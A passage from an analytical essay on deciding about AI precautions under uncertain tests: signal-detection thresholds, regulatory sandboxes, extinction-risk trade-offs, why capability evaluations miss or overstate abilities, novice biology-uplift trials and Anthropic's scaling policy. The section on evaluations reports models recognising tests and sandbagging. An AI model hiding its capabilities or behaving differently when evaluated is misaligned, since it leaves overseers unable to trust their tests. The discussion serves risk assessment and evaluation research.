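Precautions can themselves cause harm, as Sunstein stressed, and the rule can account for this. Kaivanto's example is the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Some of the replacements proved toxic in animal tests, and others can cost many times more, which slows the spread of refrigeration in poor countries. Withholding the AI model might similarly set back vaccine research and so do 20 units of harm, whether or not the model is dangerous. A false alarm would then do 70 units of harm instead of 50, a missed danger would do only 980 units more harm than a caught one, and the threshold would rise from 2.45 to 3.5.

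### How well the tests discriminate

The best threshold doesn't depend on the quality of the tests, but the chance that a result will ever cross it does. Kaivanto measures this quality with a number called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Imagine that safe systems get scores scattered in a bell curve around one average, and dangerous systems get scores scattered around a higher one. Then

d′ = (average score of dangerous systems − average score of safe systems)/σ,

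where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, assumed to be the same for both groups. A larger d′ means that the two curves overlap less.

The table below applies this to the company with a 2% prior probability. The second column shows how often a randomly chosen dangerous system would outscore a randomly chosen safe one.

| d′ | Dangerous system scores higher | Dangerous / safe systems given the filter | Dangerous / safe systems withheld |
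|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | Nearly all / nearly all | Almost none / almost none |
| 1 | 76% | 97% / 82% | 35% / 8% |
| 2 | 92% | 96% / 38% | 71% / 7% |

With a poor test, the company filters every model and withholds none, because practically no score is informative enough to change that decision. If the test is good, the company can leave the filter off most safe models and withhold most of the dangerous ones. When d′ is 1, a tester who followed the scientific convention of 5% false alarms would catch only 26% of dangerous systems, which is far too few when the precaution is as small a burden as the filter.

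If d′ is zero, every test result has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the decision depends only on the prior probability and the costs. Kaivanto thinks this helps explain why the argument about AI is so polarised. People who don't trust the scientists or the regulators will act as if d′ were zero, and a small disagreement about costs can separate those who want AI stopped from those who want every restriction lifted. If they trusted the tests, they could disagree just as much about the costs and still agree to wait for the results.

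### Waiting, monitoring and sandboxes

Kaivanto compares the possible decisions to traffic lights. The light is red when a missed danger is so much worse than a false alarm, or so likely, that the regulator should intervene whatever the current tests show. It is green when the regulator should allow the product whatever they show. It is amber when the test results could justify either decision, and the regulator should then wait and monitor.

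The amber zone widens as the tests improve. In Kaivanto's illustrations, a decision counts as red or green once there is less than about a 0.3% chance of a result that points the other way. With a d′ of 0.2, the amber zone lies between thresholds of about 0.56 and 1.8, so the filter is red (install it now) and withholding the model is green (don't withhold it). With a d′ of 1, the zone stretches from about 0.04 to 26, and both decisions fall inside it. Waiting therefore becomes more attractive as the tests improve, while poor tests are a reason to decide now, whether for or against the precaution. A company that waits still needs an interim policy, which at a 2% chance of danger means keeping the filter on.

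Kaivanto uses the same scheme to explain *regulatory sandboxes*. In a sandbox, a regulator lets firms try a new product under supervision, on a limited scale and for a limited time, often about six months, and sometimes exempts them temporarily from certain rules. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one under that name in 2016, for financial technology, and 142 were active worldwide by 2024. Britain's medicines regulator opened one for AI medical devices in May 2024. The EU's AI Act, as adopted that year, required each member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2026. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), the OECD thinks sandboxes work best where the rules are unclear, the innovation is promising, and regulators can learn things from live testing that they can't learn from a consultation or an ordinary pilot project.

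In Kaivanto's account, the limits on scale and time keep the costs of error from becoming extreme, so the product starts in the amber zone. Meanwhile, the regulator learns more about the costs, and the tests improve. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) adds a formal argument for moving a sandbox's boundaries as evidence comes in, much like the speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose. The regulator should move the boundaries only when its own belief about safety changes.

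A small trial doesn't necessarily make the costs less unequal, though. If a tenth as many people use a product, the harm and the benefit may both fall to a tenth, leaving F/M unchanged. A sandbox helps when supervision reduces the harm by a larger proportion than the benefit, for instance because a supervisor can stop the trial. That seems plausible for a medical device but less certain for help with biological weapons, where one malicious user among a few hundred could do nearly all the damage. The company would therefore have to choose those users very carefully.

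Kaivanto doubts that sandboxes suit general-purpose AI models. People can use such a model for almost anything, naively or maliciously, and can often run a copy in another country, so a regulator can't list the possible harms and their costs. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to certify a general-purpose model as safe overall. Taken strictly, though, the objection would also rule out the signal-detection rule for these models, since the rule needs the same costs. A company can still use a sandbox and the rule for a narrower question, such as whether to give particular laboratories access to a model's virology skills, because it then has to estimate the costs of only one feared outcome and one restriction.

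### When the benefits are enormous too

A filter on virology questions gives up very little, but restricting advanced AI as a whole could mean forgoing benefits as extraordinary as the danger. The benefits and the danger probably go together, because an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten human survival. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for such benefits.

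In his simplest model, using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g each year and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. People should keep using the AI as long as

δ × v ≤ g.

In the United States, a year of life is usually valued at about $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the risk from a year of AI is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, while the gain is 10% of consumption, so people should go ahead. As they grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so v rises. They should stop when it reaches 10.

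How soon they should stop depends on γ, the measure of risk aversion. With γ at 1 (log utility), they should run the AI for 40 years. Over that time, consumption grows 55-fold and there is about a one in three chance that everyone dies. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% risk of extinction. If δ were 2% instead of 1%, the yearly cost would be 12% from the start, so they should never switch the AI on. Jones admits that he made up both values of δ.

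His second model doesn't require choosing one. People face a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and he calculates the highest risk worth taking.

| | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year, and death rates halved | 29.0% | 26.5% |

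When γ is above 1, infinite wealth adds surprisingly little, because there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life. Longer lives add much more, because the gamble then trades one risk of death against another and that limit doesn't apply.

These cutoffs fit the signal-detection rule. Someone who would accept at most a 4.9% risk is treating extinction as about 19 times as bad as doing without AI. At a cutoff of 29%, extinction is only about two and a half times as bad. On Jones's assumptions, losing the chance to double everyone's lifespan comes fairly close to being as bad as extinction, although people who argue from asymmetry often assume that nothing could come close.

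Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes further and reverses the asymmetry. He considers only people who are already alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it would then increase their life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the risk that it kills everyone, so any risk below 97% would do. Extinction would cost each person 40 years and never building superintelligence would cost them 1,360, which makes the false alarm 34 times as bad as the missed danger. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, for whom refusing surgery is also likely to be fatal. If medicine gained people only 20 more years, the cutoff would drop to 33%.

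Olle Häggström was appalled by the calculation. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations and what people actually want, and that Bostrom says nothing about asking for their consent. He thinks few people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom states openly that he is setting future generations aside, but they matter a great deal to the result. In Jones's model, caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk from an AI that brings infinite wealth towards zero. If the AI also extends lives, caring more about the future can instead raise the acceptable risk above 90%.

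The ratio of costs depends on moral questions that no test can answer, such as whether people who don't yet exist count. But the 97% comes from a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it, and hardly anyone faces that choice. When Bostrom lets the risk fall over time as safety research progresses, the best plan is often to wait, usually for a few years at most, and longer if people discount distant benefits. He favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully. Delay gives up much less than abandonment, so a much smaller asymmetry in costs can justify it.

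The same is true of spending money on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced activity to counter a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% from Covid-19. So Jones, whose models can justify risking extinction for the sake of longer lives, also supports a very large safety budget. It is uncertain how much risk such a budget would remove, but it would leave most of the benefits of AI intact.

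### Probabilities nobody can pin down

All these calculations need a probability of danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anybody has a usable one for extinction. Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, responds to this sort of doubt with an example of two imaginary pesticides. After one preliminary study of each, pesticide A looks very likely to cause cancer and pesticide B shows no sign of it. A regulator who assumes each pesticide is dangerous until proven safe has to treat them alike. Tomasik would rather give A a 90% chance of being carcinogenic and B a 40% chance. He accepts that these figures are rough, but thinks assuming 100% for both would be even more arbitrary. He also thinks expected values favour developing a transformative technology slowly, since humanity could enjoy it for billions of years, though this argument overlooks people who cannot safely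 wait, like Bostrom's heart patient.

Tomasik is right that a rough guess beats a fixed assumption when there is some evidence to guess from. When there is very little, someone can check whether a whole range of prior probabilities supports the same decision. Before any tests, the filter in the worked example is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 0.5%, withholding the model if it is above 4.8%, and the long halt if it is above 33%. If the company can say only that the chance is between 2% and 10%, it still knows that it should install the filter and reject the halt.

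Whether to withhold the model is harder to decide, because the range includes probabilities above and below 4.8%. A pessimist might judge each option by the probability in the range that makes it look worst. Releasing the model would then have an expected cost of 100, based on a 10% chance of danger, and withholding it would have an expected cost of 49, so the pessimist would withhold it. An optimist who judged each option by its most favourable probability would release it, because the expected costs would be 20 for release and 45 for withholding. The evidence doesn't determine which rule to use. If the range is wide enough, the pessimist's rule becomes maximin, which would justify even the long halt.

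Some ranges are that wide. Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, joked that he got his 2% chance of AI destroying humanity by taking the geometric mean of what two groups of friends would consider sane, about 50% for one and 0.1% for the other. If the company's estimates varied that much, even the filter would be unjustified at the low end of the range, and even the halt would be justified at the high end. The company would have to narrow the range before the rule could help.

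Many people think that developers should protect an AI's welfare once its chance of being sentient, meaning capable of experiences that feel good or bad, passes some threshold. In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, the philosopher Tom McClelland (2026) replies that uncertainty about AI sentience also prevents anyone from saying which side of the threshold a system is on. Researchers disagree about what would count as a sign of consciousness, how much weight each sign should get, and whether signs developed for animals apply to machines at all, so every estimate has a wide margin of error.

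McClelland argues that we can't avoid the threshold by refusing to build any AI that *might* be conscious, because people also disagree, and are unsure, about which systems those are. Some are confident that today's language models aren't conscious, while others think the question is open.

The same objection applies to dangerous capabilities. A company that restricts any model with more than a 4.8% chance of being dangerous has to know whether its model is above or below that line. But a mistake near the line does little harm, because the two options are almost equally good. Suppose the company withholds a model that it thinks has a 6% chance of being dangerous, when a better-informed observer would say 4%. Withholding the model has an expected cost of 48 units and releasing it would have had an expected cost of 40, so the company loses 8 units. If the better estimate were 0.1%, it would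 lose about 49. McClelland's objection is therefore serious only when the margins of error are very wide. He thinks they are for consciousness, which he considers deeply resistant to scientific study.

Capabilities should be easier to study than consciousness. McClelland proposes replacing the question of whether an AI is conscious with the easier question of whether it has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. Researchers make a similar substitution when they run uplift studies with harmless bacteria instead of dangerous ones, and they can expect to narrow the range of plausible answers with more work.

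### Very small chances of very large losses

The rule is least trustworthy when a tiny probability multiplies an enormous loss. Häggström considers a one in a million chance that releasing GPT-5 would kill all eight billion people on Earth. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, which seems far too many for one product. If the calculation also includes the 10¹⁶ people who might live in future, on one of Bostrom's more cautious estimates, the expected number rises to 10 billion. Some of his other estimates assume that humanity settles other galaxies or that people can live as software, and they are so large that even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ yields trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks that crossing the street has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of setting off a global catastrophe, so anyone who took these calculations literally could hardly justify crossing it.

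Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises you a huge reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but however small a chance you give his story, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. In the signal-detection rule, an unlimited M pushes the threshold to zero, so any precaution passes whatever the tests show.

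Häggström takes the 8,000 deaths very seriously but won't call the release forbidden on that basis alone, and he doesn't say how large a benefit would outweigh them. His caution seems right. Bostrom counts about 170,000 deaths a day, so 8,000 people die in a little over an hour. A technology that ended disease two hours sooner would outweigh those deaths. GPT-5 was never likely to do that alone, but people can weigh a figure like 8,000 deaths against other things.

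The mugging can also favour recklessness. In Jones's model, if γ is 1 or less and AI promises infinite consumption, people should accept any risk of extinction short of certainty. Jones finds this unappealing, and partly for that reason prefers higher values of γ, which cap how good the outcome can be. Anyone who wants to stop tiny probabilities of infinite reward from deciding everything has little reason to object to a cap on losses too. Kaivanto requires all costs to be finite, and says the rule does not cover people who refuse to trade some value against anything else, as the strictest advocates of both precaution and innovation do. But a finite loss can still be large enough to cause the same problem, and people will disagree about where to set the cap.

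Another common response is to ignore any risk below a fixed probability, which regulators call *de minimis*. Kaivanto objects that no single probability suits every case, because the point where a risk stops mattering also depends on how bad each kind of error would be and how good the tests are. For example, a one in a million chance of losing a city might justify an hour's work, though the same chance of a ruined afternoon deserves no thought.

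The risk levels that people say they would tolerate also depend on how bad they think each kind of error would be. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson defines his "Faust parameter" as the risk of catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Häggström reports it more broadly, as the extinction risk that Aaronson would accept from continued AI development. Aaronson says it "might be as high as 0.02", which would mean he judges the catastrophe about 49 times as bad as never getting the answers. Price's benchmark of one in 10 million, which he took from aviation, would make extinction about 10 million times as bad as forgoing AI. Their figures differ mainly because they value the benefits differently, and neither is an estimate of how dangerous AI is.

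Some readers mistook the 2% risk that Aaronson would tolerate for a forecast, so he gave one. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2% too, and the chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity at about the same or higher. Together, these forecasts mean that AI leaves the overall risk of extinction roughly unchanged or lowers it, so he could favour going ahead, "with extreme caution", without relying on his tolerance for added risk.

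## What a test that finds nothing shows

In the worked example, the company's model passes the better test about nine times in ten, and the company will want to treat a pass as good news. A search that finds nothing is evidence of absence only to the extent that it would have found the thing if it were there. Critics may reply that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence, but that saying is wrong as a general rule. Someone who looks into a small garage and sees no car has excellent evidence that there is no car, because they would have seen it, whereas glancing around a cluttered house without seeing their keys would tell them very little.

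### How reassuring a pass is

With *p* again as the probability of danger before the test, let *m* be the share of dangerous models that the test misses and *f* the share of safe models that it wrongly flags. The probability of danger after a pass is

P(danger | pass) = mp / (mp + (1 − f)(1 − p)).

As before, a pass on the better test lowers the probability from 2% to about 0.45%. The weaker test misses 70% of dangerous models, so a pass lowers it only to about 1.75%. This table keeps *f* at the better test's 10% and varies the miss rate.

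| Dangerous models the test misses | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 0.11% |
| 20% | 0.45% |
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 2.0% |

In the last row, dangerous and safe models pass equally often, so the company learns nothing. False alarms matter much less here. Even if the better test never raised one, the chance of danger after a pass would still be 0.41%.

The filter on virology questions was worth having if the chance of danger was above about 0.5%. A pass on the better test puts the chance just below that, so the company can remove the filter. But if the test misses 23% of dangerous models rather than 20%, the chance of danger after a pass is 0.52% and the filter should stay. Nobody knows the miss rate of a real capability evaluation that accurately. To measure it directly, testers would have to count how many models the test caught from a collection already known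 to be dangerous, and they have no such collection. People who disagree about a clean result are therefore mostly disagreeing about how often the test misses, and they have to argue about it indirectly.

### Why evaluations miss abilities

Bengio and colleagues use the term *evaluation gap* for the difference, in either direction, between how a system performs in tests before release and how it performs in use. They also warn that a system's score depends heavily on the examples and wording the tester chooses, which makes it difficult to prove that the system can't do something.

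One common reason a test misses a capability is that the testers don't get the model to perform at its best. After the release of some models, outsiders reportedly built software around them that brought out more hacking ability than the developers' tests had shown. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, a model wrote instructions for a robot to join pieces of DNA. All three attempts in a real laboratory worked, but the model did less well in a simulator. The researchers suspect that in the simulator it didn't always use the software it had for checking its work. In the laboratory, they showed it each error message and it fixed the problem. Three attempts are too few to give a success rate, but a company that had run only the simulation would have underestimated the model.

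A model can also become more capable after the test. Many recent models give better answers with more computing power per question, so a user with a larger budget may have a stronger system than the one the developer tested. Other companies may need months to build useful tools on top of a model. Some harms appear only in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues describe language models that developers had adjusted to sound warm. These models made errors such as unsafe medical advice at rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

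Testers often use a substitute for the dangerous task, and how informative the result is depends on whether the substitute is easier or harder than the real task. Answering written questions about virology is easier than making a virus. A model that does badly on the questions probably can't help a novice much, so a low score is good evidence of safety, but a high score doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, companies used to rely on such low scores to help rule out risks. Models now beat experts on most of the biology benchmarks. Researchers call a benchmark *saturated* once nearly every model scores near the top, and at that point it can no longer distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

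Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models in one study represented test prompts differently from ordinary ones. When given one prompt of each kind, the researchers could use these internal differences to identify the test more than 70% of the time for each model, compared with 50% by guessing. It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

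A model's ability to recognise tests is probably a bigger problem for tests of how it chooses to behave than for tests of what it can do. A model that recognises a virology quiz will still get the answers right unless it deliberately does badly, which researchers call *sandbagging* and have seen in experiments. A capability test misses a danger in this way only if the model both recognises the test and sandbags.

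These causes limit how much a company gains from running more tests, and many clean results may be little better evidence than one. Suppose the model passes two tests that are each as good as the better test. If they miss dangerous models for unrelated reasons, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. If the same team runs both tests with the same poor prompts, the second is likely to miss whatever the first missed, and the chance stays close to 0.45%.

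### Why evaluations overstate abilities

A high score can be just as misleading. Developers sometimes train a model on data that includes the test questions, so it may have memorised the answers. In multiple-choice tests, a model can often find a shortcut to the right option. Even without these problems, a high score may not translate into useful work. Bengio and colleagues mention a coding agent whose programs ran correctly but needed a lot of human work on documentation, formatting and quality before anyone could use them. In another study, experienced programmers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down by 19% on complex tasks.

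OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, points out that many biology benchmarks use charts and images that scientists selected for publication. Everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, blurry images and contradictory observations, so a model that reads published figures well may still give poor guidance in the lab.

The size of an effect can also sound more alarming than it is. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices using language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems, and on three of the four benchmarks with an expert comparison, they beat experts who had only the internet. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from roughly 5% to 17%,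 so the novices still got most answers wrong, and that the study involved no lab work. But the study may understate what the models can do, because models working alone often outperformed the novices who were using them.

### The novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether a model can help a novice with real laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.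 Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to work out for themselves which materials to request. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
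| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

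With these figures, and assuming the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, a trial that finds no significant difference is 0.27/0.95, or 0.28, times as likely if AI triples the odds as it is if AI has no effect. For a doubling, the ratio is 0.64/0.95, or 0.67. By Bayes' theorem, someone who thought a tripling and no effect equally likely should lower the chance of a tripling from 50% to about 22%. The same calculation for a doubling lowers its chance only to about 40%. The group with AI did slightly worse, which should lower both chances a little more. The result is fairly good evidence against the large effect that the planners had expected, and weak evidence against a smaller one.

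Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, but the estimate fits modest help better than no help.

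One of the researchers wrote in METR's post that the result surprised most of the experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the result and one another's forecasts.

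The trial may overstate or understate the real danger, and it is hard to say which. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, which someone making a weapon would have to obtain, and they did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

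A later analysis makes the result less reassuring about newer models. Many people had attributed the result to *tacit knowledge*, practical skill learned only by doing laboratory work, which a better chatbot might not supply. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task required participants to choose pieces of DNA and join them. The original records seemed to show that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had chosen correctly, but many of them had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their final attempt with pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

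Up to 41% of the participants who started with a workable plan managed the manual part, and many of the others failed before their manual skill was tested. The models had often given wrong advice about which plan to choose, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Nobody can tell how many of the misdirected participants would have succeeded with better advice. Still, a company shouldn't use a clean result from 2025 to clear a model released in late 2026, especially when four new frontier models came out during the trial.

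Smaller trials are even easier to misread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either Reflection's model Beam or another model, Kimi K3. The trial had few participants and no laboratory work, and Reflection acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant. One participant earned about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's combined score. Reflection concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

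The trial can't support that conclusion. With a small sample and one extreme result, it didn't settle the question. The extreme result also deserves more attention than it would get in most experiments, because an attack needs only one capable person. A company should want to know how that participant did so well, even if the average novice made no progress.

### When the argument for safety may be wrong

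Sometimes a clean result comes from a calculation and not an experiment, and the calculated risk is so small that it seems to end the discussion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such a number at face value. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

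P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A),

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance of a flaw and, if there is one, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake.

Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong in roughly 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on it. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had left a reaction involving one form of lithium out of their calculations. The yield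 was 15 megatons, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, some people worried that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and that the stars and the Moon are still there. One influential analysis used this kind of evidence, in an argument of about 30 steps, to put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis was estimating.

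The argument did have a serious gap, which the experts had missed. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival so far is poor evidence of safety, because anyone alive to consider the question will find that their planet has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. Nobody can ever see this test fail, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument with evidence about when planets formed, and found that the risk was still very low, below one in a trillion per year.

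Ord and colleagues then considered the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which critics feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They worked backwards from the number of deaths people might accept. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, keeping expected deaths below 1,000 required the risk of disaster to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw in the collider's safety report was as low as one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought that assuming so low a figure without a substantial argument would be bold, and that the report shouldn't settle the question.

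That last probability is the weakest part of their case. If a safety report is flawed, people are left with what they had reason to believe without it, and it isn't obvious that this should include even a 0.15% chance that a collider will destroy the planet. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. Suppose there was a one in 10,000 chance that his reasoning was flawed, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it was. The risk would then be 10⁻¹⁰, which is 10³⁰ times his figure but still less than one expected death. Ord and colleagues are right that nobody can support a number like 10⁻⁴⁰, but the corrected number need not be worrying.

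They also answer several objections. Extra uncertainty could in principle lower a risk as well as raise it, but almost any correction to an estimate already close to zero will raise it. Nobody can remove all doubt, but a second, independent argument can reduce it. The study of black holes at the Geneva collider gave three arguments. The first was that such black holes would decay. The second was that if they didn't, they would keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have caused the same damage. The third was that if they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Finally, the reasoning doesn't forbid harmless acts like dropping a pencil, because there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, and *not* dropping it seems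 just as likely to.

AI developers rarely claim a risk as low as one in a billion, so doubts about their tests can't multiply the risk a thousandfold, but they can still change a decision. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the better test was worthless, perhaps because the testers set it up badly. There is then a 90% chance that the company's estimate of 0.45% is right and a 10% chance that the estimate should go back to 2%, which averages about 0.6%. That is above the 0.5% at which the filter is worth having, so the company should keep it. Any chance greater than about 3% that the test was worthless would be enough to justify keeping the filter.

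### Can the danger be tested at all?

If people can blame every clean result on poor prompting, an easy proxy or a model that recognised the test, a sceptic may reasonably ask what result would ever reassure them. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that superintelligence would kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize, say they expected a book with that title to be full of evidence but found that it wasn't.

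Probability theory supports part of this complaint. The probability someone assigns before a test has to equal the average of the probabilities they would assign after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the worked example, there is an 11.4% chance of a flag, which would raise the probability of danger to 14%, and an 88.6% chance of a pass, which would lower it to 0.45%. The weighted average is 2%, the company's starting probability. Someone who would have been alarmed if AI had tripled the novices' success therefore has to be at least a little reassured that it didn't. They may be only slightly reassured, since a likely result usually changes people's estimates less than a surprising one.

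The same rule applies to sceptics. If they think high benchmark scores are no evidence of danger, they had no reason to be reassured by low scores a few years earlier.

The complaint mostly fails for the suspect model, because people can test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work. Hong and colleagues have shown roughly how. A larger trial with newer models and better-trained users could give a much clearer answer, whether yes or no.

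The complaint has more force against predictions about superintelligence. Someone who expects today's models to be fairly harmless and a much more powerful successor to be deadly will predict the same clean results today as someone who expects AI to stay safe. Today's tests therefore can't show which prediction is right, and both rest on arguments that may be flawed. Ord and colleagues note that their reasoning works against extremely high estimates as well as extremely low ones. Suppose an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, but there is a one in five chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the chance of catastrophe is only 5%. The overall chance is then about 80%. That is still terrifying, but someone who is 99% sure of doom has to be almost certain that their argument is sound.

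These disputes are easier to settle if people say in advance what they would conclude from each result. The forecasters who studied the laboratory trial did this when they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. A company that keeps a filter on its model could likewise name the trial result that would persuade it to remove the filter.

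## What AI developers did when their tests could not settle the question

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it had to decide whether to use a filter.

### A rule that counted doubt against the model

Anthropic first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023 as a voluntary promise to apply stronger safeguards to any model that reached a capability threshold. It originally planned to use tests chosen in advance to check whether a model had reached the threshold. It changed this rule in October 2024, according to the changelog in the policy's July 2026 version. Staff now had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too strict. The company added that the science of evaluation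 was too immature to determine how wide the safety margin should be.

A model with inconclusive results therefore got the safeguards. The signal-detection rule led to the same default for the filter in the worked example. But Anthropic did not attach a probability to "sufficiently far", so outsiders can't check whether its threshold was sensible.

The rule gave different results for different models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed earlier, but had done well enough on tasks standing in for weapons work that the company expected a successor to come near the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4 also passed, but Claude Opus 4, released at the same time, did not. The company also had to show that Opus 4 didn't need the next higher level of protection, and concluded that it didn't.

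### Close to the limit

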